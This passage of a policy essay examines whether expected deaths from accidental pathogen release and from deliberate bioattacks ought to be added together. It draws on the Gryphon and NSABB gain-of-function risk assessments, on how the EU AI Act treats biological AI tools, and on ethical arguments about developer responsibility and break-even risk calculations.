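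| Source of the change | Expected deaths added per year |
|---|---|
| Lone attackers who make a known virus | 22,500, or about 57,000 from estimated means |
| States, larger groups and people who steal pathogens | not estimated |
| Accidents in known research laboratories | not estimated; could be negative |
| Accidents in weapons programmes and unregistered laboratories | not estimated; could be negative |
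| Total | unknown |

Anterola and colleagues make the same subtraction for misuse. They could calibrate their calculation for cyberattacks with public data on past incidents and tests of AI systems on simulated networks. For laboratory accidents, the equivalent data would be the number of infections and hours worked in laboratories that use AI heavily and in similar laboratories that do not. Laboratories could start recording those figures now, without waiting for an epidemic to test the estimate.

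## How official assessments and AI rules have treated the two pathways

When Lipsitch and Inglesby published their accident estimate in 2014, they also asked the US government to calculate the danger from theft and from misuse of published methods. They wrote that many scientists dismissed such misuse out of hand, and they wanted experts to first assess whether people planning it could acquire the necessary skill. They also wanted numbers in place of "unquantified and unverifiable assurances" that particular laboratories were safe.

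The government responded with the Gryphon Scientific study of 2015 and 2016. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, gave Gryphon its instructions. NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) required Gryphon to include both accidents and malevolent acts. It listed seven categories of risk: laboratory accidents, crime and terrorism, the spread of the research to more laboratories, misuse of published information, harm to farm animals, economic losses, and loss of public trust. The board acknowledged some of these overlapped. It asked Gryphon to consider how risks add up when several laboratories do the same work, but it did not ask for a total across the categories.

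### Why accidents and attacks got different methods

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2015) presented the plan for the study he led. He expected to model accidents and natural disasters mathematically. For attacks on laboratories, he planned to compare the aims and abilities of hostile people, as described by intelligence and police sources, with the security measures protecting the laboratories.

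The accident model multiplied together the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm from a global outbreak. Gryphon estimated the first by running many simulations through fault trees, which are diagrams of how mistakes and equipment failures can combine to cause an accident. Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) reported in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that human reliability contributed significantly to the risk in these trees.

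To assess attacks, the analysts made a grid of hostile actors, from foreign intelligence services to lone insiders, and of acts such as theft, sabotage and armed assault. They recorded whether each combination had occurred never, once or more than once at US laboratories, then checked which combinations could get past existing security. NSABB's *Working Group Draft Report* (2016), reviewing the finished study, noted that the most likely threats involved insiders, or outsiders who worked with or manipulated insiders. Outsiders had little chance of causing harm on their own if the required security systems worked.

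Gryphon called its accident assessment quantitative and its assessment of attacks semi-quantitative. NSABB described the accident work as semi-quantitative and the security work as primarily qualitative. NSABB's descriptions are more accurate. Gryphon could model what happens after an infection in some detail, but it had little information on how often accidents cause infections and even less on how often people would try to cause infections deliberately.

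### How often a theft would have to happen

Gryphon compared accidents and attacks by calculating how often attacks would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents, so it didn't need to estimate how often they actually happen. In his plan, Casagrande had illustrated this format with the example that the risk of theft equals the risk of accidents if someone attempts a theft once every 100 years.

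Gryphon could do the calculation because it matched each type of attack to an accident with similar consequences, which let it use the same outbreak model for both. According to the slides in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), the cause of the first infections matters little once a local outbreak has begun. But an attack that secretly infects a member of the public is much more likely to start an outbreak than an accident that infects a laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them.

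If the virus is the same and outbreaks from either source would be equally deadly, the two risks are equal when

f × q = r × s

where r is the number of accidental infections per year, s the chance that one of them starts a local outbreak, f the number of secret infections of the public per year, and q the chance that one of those starts a local outbreak. Suppose that accidents infect a worker once every five years and that 2 per cent of these infections start an outbreak. Suppose also that a secret infection of the public has a 40 per cent chance of starting one. The break-even frequency is then 0.2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.4, or once every 100 years.

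These numbers are invented, but the answer is within Gryphon's range of once every 50 to 200 years. Gryphon thought past thefts were frequent enough, by that standard, for biosecurity to deserve as much consideration as biosafety. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016) record a stronger version of this conclusion, that security breaches pose at least as much risk as safety breaches. Thomas Inglesby, who co-wrote the 2014 request and spoke at the same meeting, found the result notable because accidents had dominated the debate for three years.

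A break-even frequency can also be used to add the two risks. If b is the break-even interval in years and T is the actual average interval between such attacks, then

total risk = accident risk × (1 + b ÷ T)

If the break-even interval is 100 years and there is one attack every 25 years, attacks are four times as dangerous as accidents, and the total risk is five times the accident risk. With one attack every 400 years, the total is only a quarter higher than the accident risk. If attacks happened once a century, they would be between half and twice as dangerous as accidents, based on Gryphon's range.

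This method still needs an estimate of T. NSABB pointed out that Gryphon assumed a malicious act would infect one person or ten, but did not estimate how likely such an act was, because "there is no way to make such an estimate". That claim is too strong, since records of laboratory thefts provide some evidence. But the formula does not count thefts that infect nobody, so including every theft would exaggerate the danger. Inglesby also doubted that anyone could predict future misuse from past incidents.

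The accident rate was also uncertain. If accidental infections were ten times rarer than Gryphon assumed, the break-even interval would rise to between 500 and 2,000 years, so attacks could be a tenth as frequent and still match the risk from accidents. Evidence that laboratories are safer than people think would therefore make attacks a larger share of the remaining risk, even if they had become no more common.

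Gryphon's categories do not quite match a division by intent at release. Its security events included the theft of an infected animal or contaminated equipment, and the possible motives in its grid included financial gain. If a burglar stole and sold a machine without knowing it was contaminated, and the buyer fell ill, Gryphon's method would treat this as a security breach. The outbreak would nonetheless belong to the accident pathway, because nobody meant to infect anyone. An analyst who added Gryphon's security risk to an accident figure covering all unintended outbreaks would count such cases twice.

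### Misuse of published research

Gryphon assessed the misuse of published information separately, as Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked, but it addressed the narrower question of whether future gain-of-function papers would give hostile people information they could not already find. For influenza, it concluded that little risk remained because the relevant methods had already been published.

This measures only the danger added by future papers, but a total of expected deaths needs to include the danger from all published knowledge. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked what people might do with published knowledge at any time in the future, while Gryphon limited its study of risks to five years.

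Inglesby disputed even the narrower conclusion. In his slides in NSABB's collection, he argued that new research would bring new information risks, perhaps including more efficient methods. He also objected that Gryphon had considered benefits beyond the five-year limit but not risks, even though risks persist once created. His objection is stronger if AI makes old papers easier to use, because a published method can then become more dangerous without any further publication.

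Published research can also lead to accidents if a well-meaning scientist repeats the experiment in a less careful laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby had warned that danger would increase as less experienced laboratories took up the work. In its instructions, NSABB categorized this risk as proliferation and noted that biosafety standards differ between countries.

Casagrande and colleagues estimated that about 40 US research groups had both the ability and enough interest to take up gain-of-function work. They also examined how three earlier discoveries had spread. Some hardly spread, while the most popular reached about 30 groups in the United States and 70 worldwide. These figures could have been used in an accident estimate, because 70 groups doing equally risky work would have 70 times the expected deaths of one. However, Gryphon's information assessment covered only people who wanted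 to cause harm. An assessment limited to misuse would leave out both the well-meaning scientist who learns a technique from a journal article and the hobbyist who learns one from an AI system, though either could cause an accident.

### Risk compared with what?

Gryphon reported its main accident results as ratios, comparing the risk from a modified strain with the risk from an unmodified strain in the same type of work. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that the team used ratios because it had little data on human error, which starts most laboratory accidents. Apart from some data on animal bites, the team had found very little on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, so it had to borrow error rates from other industries. Using ratios cancelled out much of the resulting uncertainty, since a worker is about as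 likely to spill one strain as another.

In one example, Casagrande considered an altered seasonal influenza virus that was two to three times as likely to escape local control as the original and might kill ten times as many people worldwide. Multiplying the two increases gives a risk 20 to 30 times as high. But this ratio cannot be added to expected deaths, because the number of deaths it implies depends on the risk from the original strain. Work with the altered strain could cause up to 0.3 expected deaths a year if work with the original caused 0.01, or up to 3,000 if it caused 100.

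Ratios also depend on the comparison strain. In its summaries, Gryphon first compared modified pandemic influenza viruses with the 1918 virus, partly because governments allowed research on it and partly because the analysts regarded it as the most dangerous. Inglesby objected that a pandemic much milder than 1918 would still be shocking, and that the 1918 virus should not become the threshold for acceptable risk. NSABB also noted that a very dangerous comparison strain makes any increase in risk look small.

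Gryphon then found that the 1918 virus was no longer the most dangerous, because exposure to the related 2009 virus had given many people some protection against it. In the revised analysis, the 1957 pandemic virus would cause more than 100 times as many cases as the 1918 virus. Its fatality rate would be about a tenth as high, so it would kill more than ten times as many people. A modified strain that would kill five times as many people as the 1918 virus would look alarming compared with the 1918 virus but fairly mild compared with the 1957 virus, even though its expected deaths would be the same in both comparisons.

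Stephen Eubank, who models epidemics at Virginia Tech, pointed out a more basic problem with ratios. According to the meeting minutes, he argued that a laboratory doing gain-of-function research is infinitely more likely to have an accident with a highly dangerous, highly transmissible virus than one that does no such work. The ratio is infinite because the second laboratory's risk is zero, but the additional expected deaths may still be few. The difference between the two risks is therefore more useful than the ratio to a government deciding whether to allow the work at all.

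Eubank also warned in the slides against multiplying averages when the factors are linked, and against summarising an outbreak by its mean when outcomes are usually either very small or very large.

### Converting Gryphon's results into deaths

In a short section on absolute risk, Gryphon said it knew of no laboratory-acquired infections in about 100 mostly seasonal influenza laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three might have gone unreported. On that assumption, the 100 laboratories together would start a global pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

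Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, objected that such long intervals can make work seem safe when the consequences would be enormous. He used Gryphon's inputs to calculate expected deaths for a laboratory that worked on bird flu adapted to spread between mammals and had the precautions usual for SARS research:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year, seasonal influenza | 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15% |
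| Reduction for stricter precautions | × 0.03 |
| Chance that an infection starts a local outbreak | × 2% |
| Chance that a local outbreak becomes a pandemic | × 20% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.18 in a million |
| Deaths if a quarter of 7.3 billion people are infected and 5% of them die | about 91 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 16.4 |

Only the last two rows required Klotz's own assumptions about severity. If thefts happened at the break-even frequency calculated from these accident figures, they would add another 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year, for a total of about 33. Gryphon could therefore have provided a rough sum of accidents and thefts, with a warning that the inputs were weak.

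Klotz thought his own result was too low. He argued that an infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, so the calculation did not need a separate 2 per cent chance of a local outbreak. Removing that step raises expected deaths fiftyfold, to about 820 per laboratory-year. But this assumes that every infected worker starts a local outbreak. Gryphon's lower figure is more reasonable when a laboratory notices the infection in time to isolate the worker, while Klotz's is closer to the truth when the laboratory misses it.

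Klotz's criticism of the infection rate was stronger. Seasonal influenza often causes no symptoms, and a researcher who did fall ill would probably assume they had caught it in the community rather than the laboratory. He also criticised Gryphon for ignoring the infections that laboratories holding select agents had reported to the government.

Ron Fouchier, who had calculated a far lower risk, made the opposite criticism. He said the assessment disregarded the extra precautions at laboratories like his, and that its estimate of absolute risk was hypothetical because nobody had recorded an infection with the viruses in question. Neither critic had a decisive argument, because the data were so scarce that the infection rate could have been well above or well below Gryphon's guess.

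### What the advisers did with the results

NSABB praised the study as thorough but warned against reading too much into its ratios. It thought a doubling of risk probably fell within the margin of uncertainty, and that even a five- to tenfold increase might not matter if the starting risk was very small. It also noted that Gryphon had not expressed risks and benefits in comparable terms, so nobody could subtract one from the other.

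Casagrande also saw the numbers as hard to use because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding research on a new strain while paying for research on natural strains that posed more pandemic risk. He proposed setting a maximum risk for each level of laboratory containment, whatever the pathogen or experiment. Such a limit would require an absolute estimate of risk, which his own study could not provide with any confidence. He therefore called for research on human error in biology laboratories, funded at least as well as similar research in the chemical, nuclear and transport industries.

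In draft recommendations discussed in January 2016, the board proposed that officials identify the small group of experiments that might produce especially dangerous pathogens and review each one for both biosafety and biosecurity before funding it. The researchers would have to show that they could do the work safely and securely, that no less risky method would answer the same question, and that the potential benefits justified the potential risks. These recommendations did not depend on a total. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records that members met again on 24 May to finalise the report.

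Under this proposal, the same reviewers would consider the risks of both accidents and attacks but would not add them together. They could reject a project if either risk was too great, but the proposal had no rule for projects where each risk was tolerable alone and the two together were not. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health, thought Gryphon had understated the risk of not doing research that public health needed. Including that risk would add a third to the comparison.

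### Accidents under the EU's AI Act

Gryphon also considered safer alternatives to gain-of-function experiments and concluded that purely computational research posed "no safety risk (an information risk only)". This is correct as long as the work stays on a computer. But if someone builds a pathogen that the software designed, a lab worker can catch it. Whether the software's developer should have to consider that accident is a question for AI rules.

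The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and reduce their models' dangers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these duties apply to biological AI. It focuses on misuse, but the passages it quotes are also relevant to accidents.

The Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security" and other interests. This definition does not refer to intent. If a language model helped a hobbyist grow a virus, and the hobbyist accidentally caught it and started an epidemic, the harm to public health would be the same as if the hobbyist had done it deliberately. Such accidents are also hard to call unforeseeable after GovAI publicly warned in August 2026 that AI would bring more inexperienced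 people into biological work.

A recital, or explanatory passage at the front of the Act, gives biological risks as an example and refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development". The word "including" suggests that weapons are only one example, though a company could argue that the recital shows legislators were mainly worried about weapons. On balance, the wording supports counting accidents by well-meaning users. The definition of systemic risk also limits which accidents count, because the risk must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. A spill that would have happened without the model is outside the definition, much as it is outside the AI increment.

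These duties apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3, the subject of the paper by Qureshi and colleagues, is a biological design tool that proposes new proteins. Anyone can download its smallest version. Under the Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform many distinct tasks, but the Act does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. Non-binding guidelines from the European Commission suggest two tests, based on the amount of computation used in training and the ability to generate language. ESM3 exceeds the computing threshold about tenfold but produces proteins, not human language.

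Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the automatic threshold, and the criteria for such a decision mention biological sequences. But the model must still count as general-purpose, so the Act covers neither accidents nor attacks involving tools like ESM3. A general AI agent that operates such a tool could still fall under the Act because it generates language. Whether the Act covers an accident might then depend on whether the user ran the design tool directly or asked an agent to run it.

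The usual method of assessment may miss accidents even where a rule's wording covers them. Qureshi and colleagues use a chain of seven steps to show how ESM3 could increase risk. The chain begins with the intention to attack and ends with release into a target population. They judge that the model could make four of the steps easier. A well-meaning user never takes the first step, so the chain leaves out accidents, even though some of the laboratory work leading to one would be similar.

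*Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes two separate scenarios. In one, a malicious actor makes and uses a pathogen or toxin, and in the other, scientists doing legitimate research have an accident. Each scenario has its own series of stages, and the report matches policy proposals to those stages. An AI developer could assess a model against both scenarios.

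The results might call for different safeguards. Qureshi and colleagues describe access restrictions as a typical way to reduce misuse. Checking users' identities and employers could keep out many attackers, and hobbyists too, but it would not prevent an accident in an approved laboratory. To prevent that, a developer would also need to know whether the laboratory can do the work safely, which GovAI's proposed biosafety certificates are meant to show.

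## What a single total helps to decide and what it hides

The case for adding accidents and attacks together starts from the fact that an influenza epidemic kills people whether a laboratory worker spilled the virus or a terrorist released it. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Douglas suggests giving equal weight to outcomes that are equally likely and equally bad, unless there is a sound argument for treating them differently. By that standard, anyone who leaves accidents out of an assessment of biological AI has to justify the omission, which has the same effect on the decision as assuming that accidents kill nobody.

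Some safeguards prevent both accidents and attacks, and an analyst who counts deaths from only one cause will undervalue such safeguards. But some decisions don't require a total.

### Permitting a project or a tool

*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that the National Institutes of Health commissioned during the funding pause, gives an invented example of research on H5N1 bird flu. Without the research, there is a 10 per cent chance that a natural pandemic kills 100 million people. The research might lead to better control measures, which would reduce expected deaths from natural pandemics by 3 million. It would also create a 1.1 per cent chance of a pandemic from a "laboratory accident or malevolent action", in some cases with a strain worse than any that would have arisen naturally.

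| Expected deaths | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 10,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Accident or attack | 0 | 2,660,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,660,000 |

If the only aim is to minimise expected deaths, the research should go ahead, but it should stop if accidents and attacks together would cause more than 3 million deaths.

Selgelid's example does not separate accidents from attacks. Suppose one panel estimates that a project would cause 1.8 million deaths from accidents, and another estimates 1.6 million from attacks. Each panel compares its own figure with the 3 million deaths the research would prevent and approves the project. Yet by their combined estimates, the project would cause 3.4 million deaths to prevent 3 million. The panels have counted the same benefit twice, once against each risk, so whoever decides whether to permit the project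 needs to add the two risks together.

The decision also depends on the benefits. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND that recommends restricting access to some biological data and AI tools. The same tools help scientists discover drugs, and restrictions could slow that work. Weighing up an AI tool means comparing the deaths it adds through accidents and attacks with the deaths it prevents, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

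Even a complete total may not settle whether to permit the research, so whoever decides also needs to know the chance of an extreme loss. The research in Selgelid's example has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that kills at least a billion people, and some people would refuse that risk to save 340,000 lives on average. Selgelid compares this to a bet on one roll of a die that costs $100,000 if it lands on six and pays $20,001 otherwise. The average gain is 83 cents, but almost anyone without millions to gamble would be foolish to accept. A stricter rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That would rule out the research, but Selgelid thinks it is too cautious because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome may be.

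Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, would rely less on such estimates, because published ones range from a serious accident in the near future to almost no chance of one. They would instead judge experiments by the importance of the question. Finding out whether an animal virus could spread among mammals might justify a dangerous experiment, while giving HIV a new means of transmission would not. Their test rules out experiments with little to offer, but deciding how much danger is acceptable for an important question still requires some estimate of both risks.

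### Dividing a safety budget

A government deciding how to spend money on safety needs to know how many deaths each measure would prevent across accidents and attacks combined. Suppose accidents cause 900 expected deaths a year and attacks cause 100. If the next $10 million could prevent either 20 deaths from accidents or 40 from attacks, it should go towards preventing attacks, even though they are the smaller danger. The total of 1,000 does not help with this choice, and the separate figures for accidents and attacks only limit how many deaths a measure could prevent.

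Many measures affect both accidental release and deliberate misuse. GovAI points out that biosecurity measures such as tracking dangerous materials also keep untrained people away from those materials, and that biosafety measures such as reporting near misses can expose work that breaks the rules.

GovAI's proposed biosafety certificates for users of high-risk AI models are an example. Hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories would have to improve or go without the model, which should prevent some accidents. Some attackers would also fail, because it is harder to get a certificate for a secret laboratory than to open an account. In this invented comparison, all three measures cost the same:

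| Measure | Accident deaths prevented per year | Attack deaths prevented per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory training | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Identity checks on AI users | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Biosafety certificates | 120 | 50 | 170 |

A biosafety office that counted only accidents would pay for training, and a security office that counted only attacks would pay for identity checks. Neither would choose certificates, although certificates prevent the most deaths in total.

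The result depends on what people do after they are turned away. If certificates and identity checks work only by excluding people, and half of those people do the same work with an unprotected model, certificates prevent 85 deaths and identity checks prevent 75. Training is then the best choice because it prevents 140. Nobody has measured any of these effects for a real AI model. An attacker employed by a certified laboratory could also pass both checks. GovAI does not consider biosafety a substitute for measures aimed specifically at the worst attacks.

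Preparing for epidemics is another measure that could affect both pathways. According to Owens, RAND's report presents it as a way to deter attackers as well as a response to outbreaks. Better preparation would also save lives after an accident, so an analyst who counted only attacks would undervalue it.

Other measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Suppose a government moves its most dangerous research into new high-containment laboratories and halves the yearly chance that an accident starts an epidemic, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, this prevents 125 expected deaths a year. But the new laboratories give 1,000 more people access to dangerous pathogens, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to someone with such access.

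If each new insider has a 1-in-100-million chance per year of deliberately starting an epidemic, the new insiders together add 25 expected deaths, and the plan still prevents 100. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, they add 250, and the plan causes 125 more deaths than it prevents. A biosafety office would report in both cases that the plan prevents 125 deaths.

The government needs the net change to decide whether to build the laboratories. The separate entries help it improve the plan. If insiders are the main problem, it could do the same research in fewer laboratories with fewer staff, or forbid anyone to work alone with the most dangerous agents.

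### Telling the public

People who hear that accidents and attacks cause 200 expected deaths a year may think that about 200 people will die every year, and lose trust in the figure when several years pass without a death. They also cannot tell from the total whether to ask for better laboratory inspections or better policing.

Selgelid argues that policy on dangerous research should reflect citizens' values and their willingness to take risks. He quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who called it unethical to put so many members of the public at risk and then consult only scientists. Some citizens may find a danger from publicly funded laboratories less acceptable than an equal danger from terrorists, or the reverse. They can apply that judgment only if officials publish the two estimates separately.

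Public concern also follows recent events. Imperiale and Casadevall recall that after the anthrax letters, people worried mainly about attacks. The worry shifted to accidents as years passed without another attack and government laboratories reported safety lapses. The two expected it to shift back if there were another attack. Publishing both figures regularly would give people a steadier basis for judging the risks than the latest incident.

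Warnings about attacks can be misused too. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) describes three uses of predictions of catastrophic bioterrorism: to argue for caution, to make a writer's subject seem important, and to frighten people into accepting the writer's solution. The first is legitimate if the prediction is true. The article also notes that even 100,000 bioterrorism deaths a year would be far fewer than the 842,000 caused each year by lack of clean drinking water. Such comparisons require a common unit, which is a reason to express accidental release and deliberate misuse in expected deaths even if nobody adds the two figures.

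*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises US officials for focusing on worst cases and for giving relative instead of absolute risks. It also says they add probabilities that they should multiply, which can greatly exaggerate the danger.

The separate entries are more useful to the public than the sum, if officials also explain the chance that nothing happens. Using Righetti's baseline, they could say there is about a 1-in-670 chance each year that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. They should add that nobody has a comparable figure for states or for people who steal pathogens.

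### What gets lost in the total

Suppose an analyst uses good records of laboratory infections to estimate 112 deaths a year from accidents, with a range of 80 to 150. The analyst's estimate for attacks is 10,000 a year, with a range of 100 to 100,000. The total is 10,112, which looks precise even though the uncertainty about attacks is far larger than 112. Readers who know that the analyst counted infections carefully may trust the total more than they should.

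The uncertain attack estimate also hides progress on preventing accidents. A reform that prevented half of the accident deaths would save 56 lives a year but reduce the total by only about 0.6 per cent. If the analyst instead reconsidered the evidence and lowered the attack estimate to 9,000, the total would fall 18 times as much, though no one would be safer.

Mistakes are harder to correct inside a total. Selgelid's 2016 paper, for example, quotes a summary that still has Lipsitch and Inglesby's uncorrected range for deaths in a pandemic. Readers can replace an accident figure based on that range only if it is listed separately from the total.

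These are good reasons not to publish a total on its own, but they do not justify ignoring attacks. Removing the attack entry would reduce the example's total to 112 and make it look much more reliable, but it would leave out nearly all of the expected deaths.

A total also does not show who could have prevented the deaths or who should pay for them. A laboratory or its government may be able to compensate victims' families after an accident, but a terrorist usually cannot. Selgelid considers it relevant to justice whether victims receive compensation and whether the people at risk are likely to benefit from the research. Two projects with the same expected deaths can therefore differ ethically.

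Counting accidents and attacks separately does not settle who is responsible either. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that focusing on researchers' intentions misses how modern research systems create risks and spread responsibility. If a hobbyist catches a virus after following an AI model's advice, the model's developer, the supplier of the materials and the regulator may share responsibility with the hobbyist.

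### Does a developer answer less for someone else's attack?

An AI company might accept that an attack would kill as many people as an accident but argue that it is less responsible for the attack, because someone else chose to carry it out. If that is right, perhaps the company should give less weight to deaths from attacks when deciding whether to release a model.

For accidents, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) argue in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* that any research that threatens public health should meet two principles from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. The research must promise benefits that no other method could provide, and those benefits must be in proportion to the risk. Research ethics has mostly protected the people who take part in experiments and left laboratory infections to occupational health. Evans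 and colleagues say this is inadequate when an infection could spread around the world.

The first principle can rule out a project that has a favourable total. An experiment that would prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 200 prevents 800 on balance, but the principle rules it out if a safer experiment would prevent the same 1,000 and cause none. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies the same code to "accidental or deliberate release", so under its version an attacker's involvement does not exempt the researcher from it.

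Douglas lists three possible reasons for discounting an attack: the scientist only allowed it to happen, foresaw it without intending it, and was at most an accomplice to another person's wrong. The first is doubtful for a developer whose product helped the attacker. The second applies to accidents too, because a responsible scientist intends neither. The case for discounting attacks but not accidents therefore depends mainly on the third reason, that another person made the final choice.

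Suzanne Uniacke discusses that reason in another chapter of the book. She compares dual-use research with the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, if the good they aim at is important enough. In her view, people are accountable for what someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or the opportunity. She gives the example of a careful bartender who can still expect that a customer will eventually drive home drunk and perhaps kill someone. People who meet both conditions also have a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander would.

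By Uniacke's standard, a developer would be accountable if it knew that its model could teach dangerous laboratory skills and released it without safeguards. Being accountable in her sense means that the developer has to take the possible deaths into account and cannot dismiss them as solely the attacker's responsibility. The developer would not necessarily be guilty, because it might have a good enough justification.

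In the same book, Seumas Miller proposes a "no means to harm" principle, which says that people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great deliberate harm if those others would do it given the chance. There are exceptions, such as giving guns to the police. Miller accepts that people may be less responsible when someone else directly causes the harm, but says they may still have some responsibility. He also thinks that people may have no responsibility for an outcome that is unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many others. That exception fits someone who discovers a basic fact about viruses better than someone who develops a model that gives an attacker step-by-step instructions.

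One person's responsibility for a death also need not reduce another's. In Miller's example, five men each stab a sixth man once, and each is fully responsible for his death, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. Likewise, an attacker's full responsibility does not make the developer innocent. Miller and Selgelid (2008) conclude in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* that scientists should sometimes avoid research when the potential for misuse is great.

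Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would reject the discount entirely. Most people who could attack never do, and the expected-death figure already reflects this through a small probability of attack. Discounting the deaths again because someone else would have to decide counts the same fact twice. Consequentialists can still agree that the attacker deserves most of the blame, since blame and punishment may deter others. The developer's share of the blame is a separate question from how many deaths it should expect.

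Someone who believes that causing harm is worse than enabling it would answer that the second discount is for moral distance, not probability. Douglas shows how to make such a discount explicit with an invented example, in which a project has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, the project would save 2,500 lives and lead to 5,000 deaths, so it should not go ahead unless each attack death counts for less than half as much as any other death.

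A discount can therefore reverse a decision, so anyone who uses one should say how large it is. A government should list the deaths in full, without a discount, because the discount reflects the developer's relation to the attacker, while the government has a duty to protect people from both careless laboratories and terrorists. A developer who believes in a discount can then apply it openly.

### Two columns and a break-even point

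The simplest alternative to a single total is a table with one column for accidents and one for attacks, both in expected deaths per year. Readers can add the columns when they need a total and see which one a new safeguard would change.

Each entry also needs a range, which is most useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. If a project prevents 1,000 deaths, and accidents and attacks together cause between 10 and 400, the project saves lives on average at any value in that range. If the range runs from 10 to 100,000, it reflects the analyst's uncertainty but does not help the government choose.

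In such cases an analyst can work backwards from the decision. LaTourrette and Willis (2007) did this in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* for a US rule on travel documents at land borders, because the data were too poor to estimate how much terrorism the rule would prevent. In the journal version, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) used a commercial risk model to estimate yearly losses from terrorism, then calculated the "critical risk reduction", the share of those losses the rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Officials could then consider whether a reduction of that size was plausible.

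For a research project or an AI tool, the unknown is usually the probability of an attack. If the project prevents B expected deaths and causes A through accidents, and an attack would kill D people, the break-even probability is

p = (B − A) ÷ D

In Douglas's example, the project would save 2,500 lives (B) and an attack would kill 100,000 people (D). Without accidents, the project saves lives on average as long as the chance of an attack is below 2.5 per cent. If accidents would cause 500 expected deaths, the limit falls to 2 per cent. If they would cause more than 2,500, the project causes more deaths than it prevents on average, even if nobody ever attacks. An analyst who leaves out accidents therefore sets the limit on the chance of an attack too high.

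The method also applies to the plan to build high-containment laboratories. The plan lowers the chance of an accidental epidemic by 1 in 20,000 a year and gives 1,000 more people access to pathogens. Expected deaths stay the same if each of those people has a 1-in-20-million chance per year of deliberately starting an epidemic. The death toll cancels out because it is the same for both kinds of epidemic.

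There is a little evidence to compare with that figure. About 10,000 people a year had access to the most tightly regulated agents in the United States, and investigators have attributed one deadly attack since 2001 to one of them. That is roughly one attack per 250,000 person-years of access. At that rate, the new laboratories would cause more deaths than they prevented if more than one insider attack in 80 started an epidemic. The true rate of attacks may be lower, because starting the count in the year of the attack inflates the estimate. If it were half as high, the threshold would be one in 40.

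The anthrax letters did not start an epidemic, but Righetti's figure for attackers who intend to start one is 20%, far above either limit. This evidence is too thin to show that the laboratories would do more harm than good, but it is enough that the government should not assume the insider risk is negligible. Before building the laboratories, the government would need to find out how many of the 1,000 new staff would handle agents that can spread between people, and whether any of those staff would ever be alone with such an agent.
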